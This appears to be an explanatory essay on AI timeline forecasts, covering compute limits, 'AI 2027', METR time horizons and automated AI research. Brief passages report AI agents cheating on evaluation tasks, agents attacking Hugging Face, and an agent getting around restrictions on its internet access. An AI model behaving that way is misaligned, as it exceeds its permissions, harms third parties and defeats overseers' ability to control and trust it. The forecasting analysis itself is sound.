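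Slower growth also runs into limits eventually. Suppose the largest companies together spend $700 billion a year on data centres and chips, and increase this by 75% a year. In less than seven years they would be spending more than the United States now produces in a year. Investors would want to see profits long before then, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. In late 2025, the investment firm Sequoia Capital (2025) expected 2026 to be a year of delays in building data centres.

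Diminishing returns would make the limits matter sooner. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, so faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it had become more expensive, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

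One reply is that AI might find ways to do more with the same chips. METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics still attribute the acceleration to Anthropic's rapidly rising spending on computing. Both could be partly right, because a company also uses computing power for experiments, which don't count as training the final model. Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress, and METR challenged that in a report within six weeks, at least for one company.

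If the physical limits slow the growth of computing power around 2030, the next few years are unusually important, and the limits won't delay everyone's forecast by the same number of years. AI may reach human level while computing power is still growing quickly, but if it doesn't, progress could become much slower. Someone who believes this could reasonably think human-level AI has a high chance of arriving by 2031 and still see a substantial chance that it takes until 2060.

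### Current dates and a change of mind

Few of the people who make these arguments give a probability for each year, and they are not all predicting the same thing:

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI fundamentally reorganises work | In a couple of decades |
| Erdil | AGI | In several decades |
| Karpathy | AGI | About a decade after 2025 |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence, but not from language models | No date in his recent remarks |
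| Marcus | No AGI yet, in his view | No date in his recent remarks |

Karpathy's forecast sounded cautious in Silicon Valley, but it points to around 2035, much earlier than the "many decades" in the MIT brief. Marcus said in September that GPT-6 Astra was not AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), but that judgement about one model isn't a forecast of how long AGI will take. Only Erdil's forecast clearly supports the brief's timeline.

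Expectations have also changed quickly. Sequoia Capital wrote in late 2025 that people in Silicon Valley had moved their dates for AGI from 2027 into the 2030s, partly because of Patel's interviews with Karpathy and other researchers. A year later, Patel moved his own date for superintelligence earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put it at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November he expected it by 2030. By superintelligence he means AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

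Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the work, such as mathematics. He argues that AI research is similar, since it also rewards trying many ideas, and that automating it would bring rapid progress everywhere else. But testing whether an idea improves a large model may take weeks of expensive computing, while a computer can check a formal proof quickly. In medicine or law, it can take years to find out whether advice was good. So even if his date for AI research is about right, his date for every other field could be much too early.

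## "AI 2027" and the arguments for years

Patel expects rapid progress in every field once AI automates AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is the best-known account of how that could happen. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month until December 2027, when its AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who wrote it with Lifland and three others. In a rougher scenario from 2021, Kokotajlo got many things wrong but anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports.

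### From automated coding to automated research

"AI 2027" tracks how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research on algorithms. A speed-up of 3 means the company learns as much in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it, including time spent waiting for experiments.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Well-specified coding, under careful management | 1.5 |
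| January 2027 | Engineering almost as good as the top experts' | 3 |
| March 2027 | All coding, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most research, though the best people still help | 10 |
| August 2027 | All the thinking involved in AI research | 25 |

In March of the scenario, OpenBrain runs enough copies of its model to match 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments need scarce chips and someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill "AI 2027" calls "research taste". Similar bottlenecks keep software releases from increasing as much as coding speed. Taste is harder to train than coding because there is less data on it and researchers wait longer to learn whether they chose well. OpenBrain uses its automated coders to build practice problems for it.

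OpenBrain keeps its engineers in March because they are better than the AI at managing its many copies. By June most of the staff have nothing useful to add, but removing everyone would still halve the speed of research. By September people can barely follow what the AI is doing. "AI 2027" therefore agrees with Malone and colleagues that people and AI work best together while each lacks something the other has, but it predicts that this period will end at the leading company within months of AI mastering coding.

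"AI 2027" dates each step by estimating how long people alone would need for it and then adjusting for the speed-up from AI. The scenario has five months between automated coding and automated research, which at an average speed-up of ten equals about four years of research at the human pace. If people would need 20 years for that step, the same speed-up would shorten it to two years. According to "AI 2027", events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

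### The authors' own dates

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that median had moved by the time they finished.

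The table gives the two authors' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row is approximate because it is based on a shift of about 18 months that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

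| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In 2022, Lifland moved his date ten years earlier after language models beat his expectations on MATH and MMLU, the same tests whose results surprised the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025, partly because it corrected its own work. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version of the group's calculations, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from 2027, but they had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which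 made the change look bigger than it was.

The forecasts changed again in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group published the update quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

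Other people with short timelines are less sure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which was written before METR's report.

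By the group's definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. This definition doesn't compare AI alone with people who use AI, so a company could meet it and still get better research by keeping some of its staff. Likewise, the AI in the report-writing example was better at every task but got more done with a person's help.

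### How the scenario has held up

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. The speed-up from AI was further behind, mainly because the group now thought it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025.

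The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The group had also drawn one of its published curves wrongly. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace on that curve, but at 104% of the pace the group's model implied.

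By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and the group used 75% to work out new dates. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an automated coder in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace it would take 28 months, until the summer of 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

The authors graded their own forecast, but they published the individual estimates, so others can check them. A bigger problem is that the grades cover the easier part of the forecast. For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. Its dramatic events of 2027 depend on AI greatly accelerating its own development, and someone who expected no such acceleration could have made many of the same predictions for 2025. "AI 2027" also clearly missed outside the laboratories when it predicted that China would start merging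 its AI companies' research into one national effort in mid-2026. The authors had found no sign of that by August.

### METR's time horizons

The trend that the authors relied on most comes from METR. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

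Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 3.5 hours. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with 3.1 hours at 80% success. If 16 hours were exact, the curve relating success to task length would imply that the model has about a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month.

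Estimates of how fast horizons are growing differ. METR's data since 2019 give a doubling time of about seven months, but its January figures for the period since 2024 give 89 days. In April 2026 Kokotajlo used four months and Lifland four and a half. The choice makes a large difference to any extrapolation. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings from 16 hours and 5.8 from 3.1 hours.

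| Doubling time | Months from 16 hours (50% success) | Months from 3.1 hours (80% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | 17 |
| 4 months | 14 | 23 |
| 7 months | 24 | 40 |

If the trend continues from May 2026, AI would start completing month-long tasks half the time between spring 2027 and spring 2028, and 80% of the time between autumn 2027 and autumn 2029. Even the slowest rate gives a short timeline. The main uncertainty is what a month-long horizon would mean.

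It would not mean that AI could do a month of anyone's job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and definite scoring criteria, and few of them are long, so METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. In June, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if successes obtained by cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. At a four-month doubling time, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

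It is also unclear how long AI's time horizon must be before it can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated three years of work at 80% success, then lowered this to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from 3.1 hours to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months if each doubling takes four months. The horizon would then reach one year in June 2029, a year later than his median forecast at the time.

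He gets an earlier date partly by expecting the doublings to speed up. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 9.3 doublings take about 25 months instead of 37, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An AI that could keep noticing and correcting its mistakes might have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete. But a steady trend and an accelerating one look almost the same at first. *AI 2027*'s version of the curve reaches about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. To get there from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks.

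### AI speeding up AI research

AI can set off an explosion of progress only if it speeds up research faster than new improvements become harder to find. Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster, but the next improvement takes 20% more work to find. The next step then takes 1.2/1.3, or 92%, as long as the last one, and progress keeps accelerating. If the next improvement takes 40% more work, each step takes 8% longer than the last, even though each model still makes research 30% faster. Cunningham and colleagues have argued that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to cause an explosion.

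The AI companies' own figures show that AI is doing more of their research work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. These figures measure who does the work, which Narayanan argued is different from how fast it goes.

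Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to estimate the gain in speed. They take *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months:

*u* after *m* months = 1 + (*u* today − 1) × 2^(*m*/*d*).

Kokotajlo put *u* at 2 in August 2026 and *d*, the doubling time of *u* − 1, at five months. He thought AI could replace the programmers when *u* reached 20. For that, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If *u* was really 1.2, close to what METR found for returning developers in its second trial, it would take 33 months. If *u* was 2 but the doubling time was three and a half months, it would take 15 months.

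The doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues point out that even if staff exaggerate, the growth is real unless their exaggeration has increased. But the two figures aren't quite comparable. The first is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR's first trial showed.

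Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging, though they had chosen the inputs for all three methods and admitted they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

The main disagreement about what happens after coding is automated is how fast AI will acquire research taste. AI Futures Project calculated that if Kokotajlo adopted Lifland's estimate of that speed, his estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years. P-Zero Research has now tested part of research taste by giving AI models eight tasks from real AI development and comparing them with 24 human experts. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*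 (2026).

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited this as one reason he moved his forecast of full self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. But the test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, not choosing which problem to study. People also chose the agents' questions in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, and the original researchers still rejected both results.

METR's November report is the strongest evidence of an actual acceleration. Anthropic had earlier looked for a sustained doubling of its pace and found none. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its Opus 5.5 system card, six weeks before the report. He adds that the acceleration is much clearer once unreleased models are included, which helps explain why outsiders missed it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop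 further acceleration, but readers can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR is also very uncertain about its estimate, and would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, the pace without AI's help would be 1.06 times the old one at the low end and 1.4 times at the high end, so the speed-up from AI would be between 1.2 (1.3 ÷ 1.06) and 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). Lifland and colleagues used the central figure, 1.7, and concluded that Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI speeds up research on algorithms 1.9 times by the end of 2026, which is about 1.45 times for progress as a whole if algorithms supply half of it. If the speed-up from AI were only 1.2, Anthropic would be behind the scenario.

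Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. In September he had thought they showed no improvement on real research tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew between June and October, but far more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extensions of METR's trend. Like Erdil, Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress because they favour tasks that are easy to score.

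METR and Naam could both be right. They looked at different companies, and METR's finding relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, which may rise faster than usefulness in messy work. Naam's data are closer to what an employer would want to know, but they cover only four months, and he notes that Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. If Anthropic published such data, and its staff's real tasks showed the same acceleration as its benchmark scores, Naam's objection would be much weaker.

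### Forecasts that assume full speed

Since August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead have forecast what would happen if AI companies went as fast as technically feasible. Before that, they hadn't agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown. To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% at full speed and 10% with a serious slowdown, and a serious slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

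That chance of a slowdown is no longer negligible. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The US government has shown less interest, with President Trump saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

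The pauses so far would barely change the dates in the table of extrapolations. Two weeks is short compared with 14 months, and a pause at one company does little to delay the first such system if a competitor close behind keeps going. A delayed release may not slow research at all. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but a company can still use an unreleased model for its own work if it thinks that is safe. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for this purpose. Customers and their employees would then see AI improve more slowly than it really was.

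A long pause across the leading companies could move every date in this debate by years, regardless of the technical trends. It would also make the forecasts harder to check. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters could say either that they were wrong or that someone had slowed development. To keep the prediction testable, they would have to decide beforehand how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, to count as a "substantial" slowdown.
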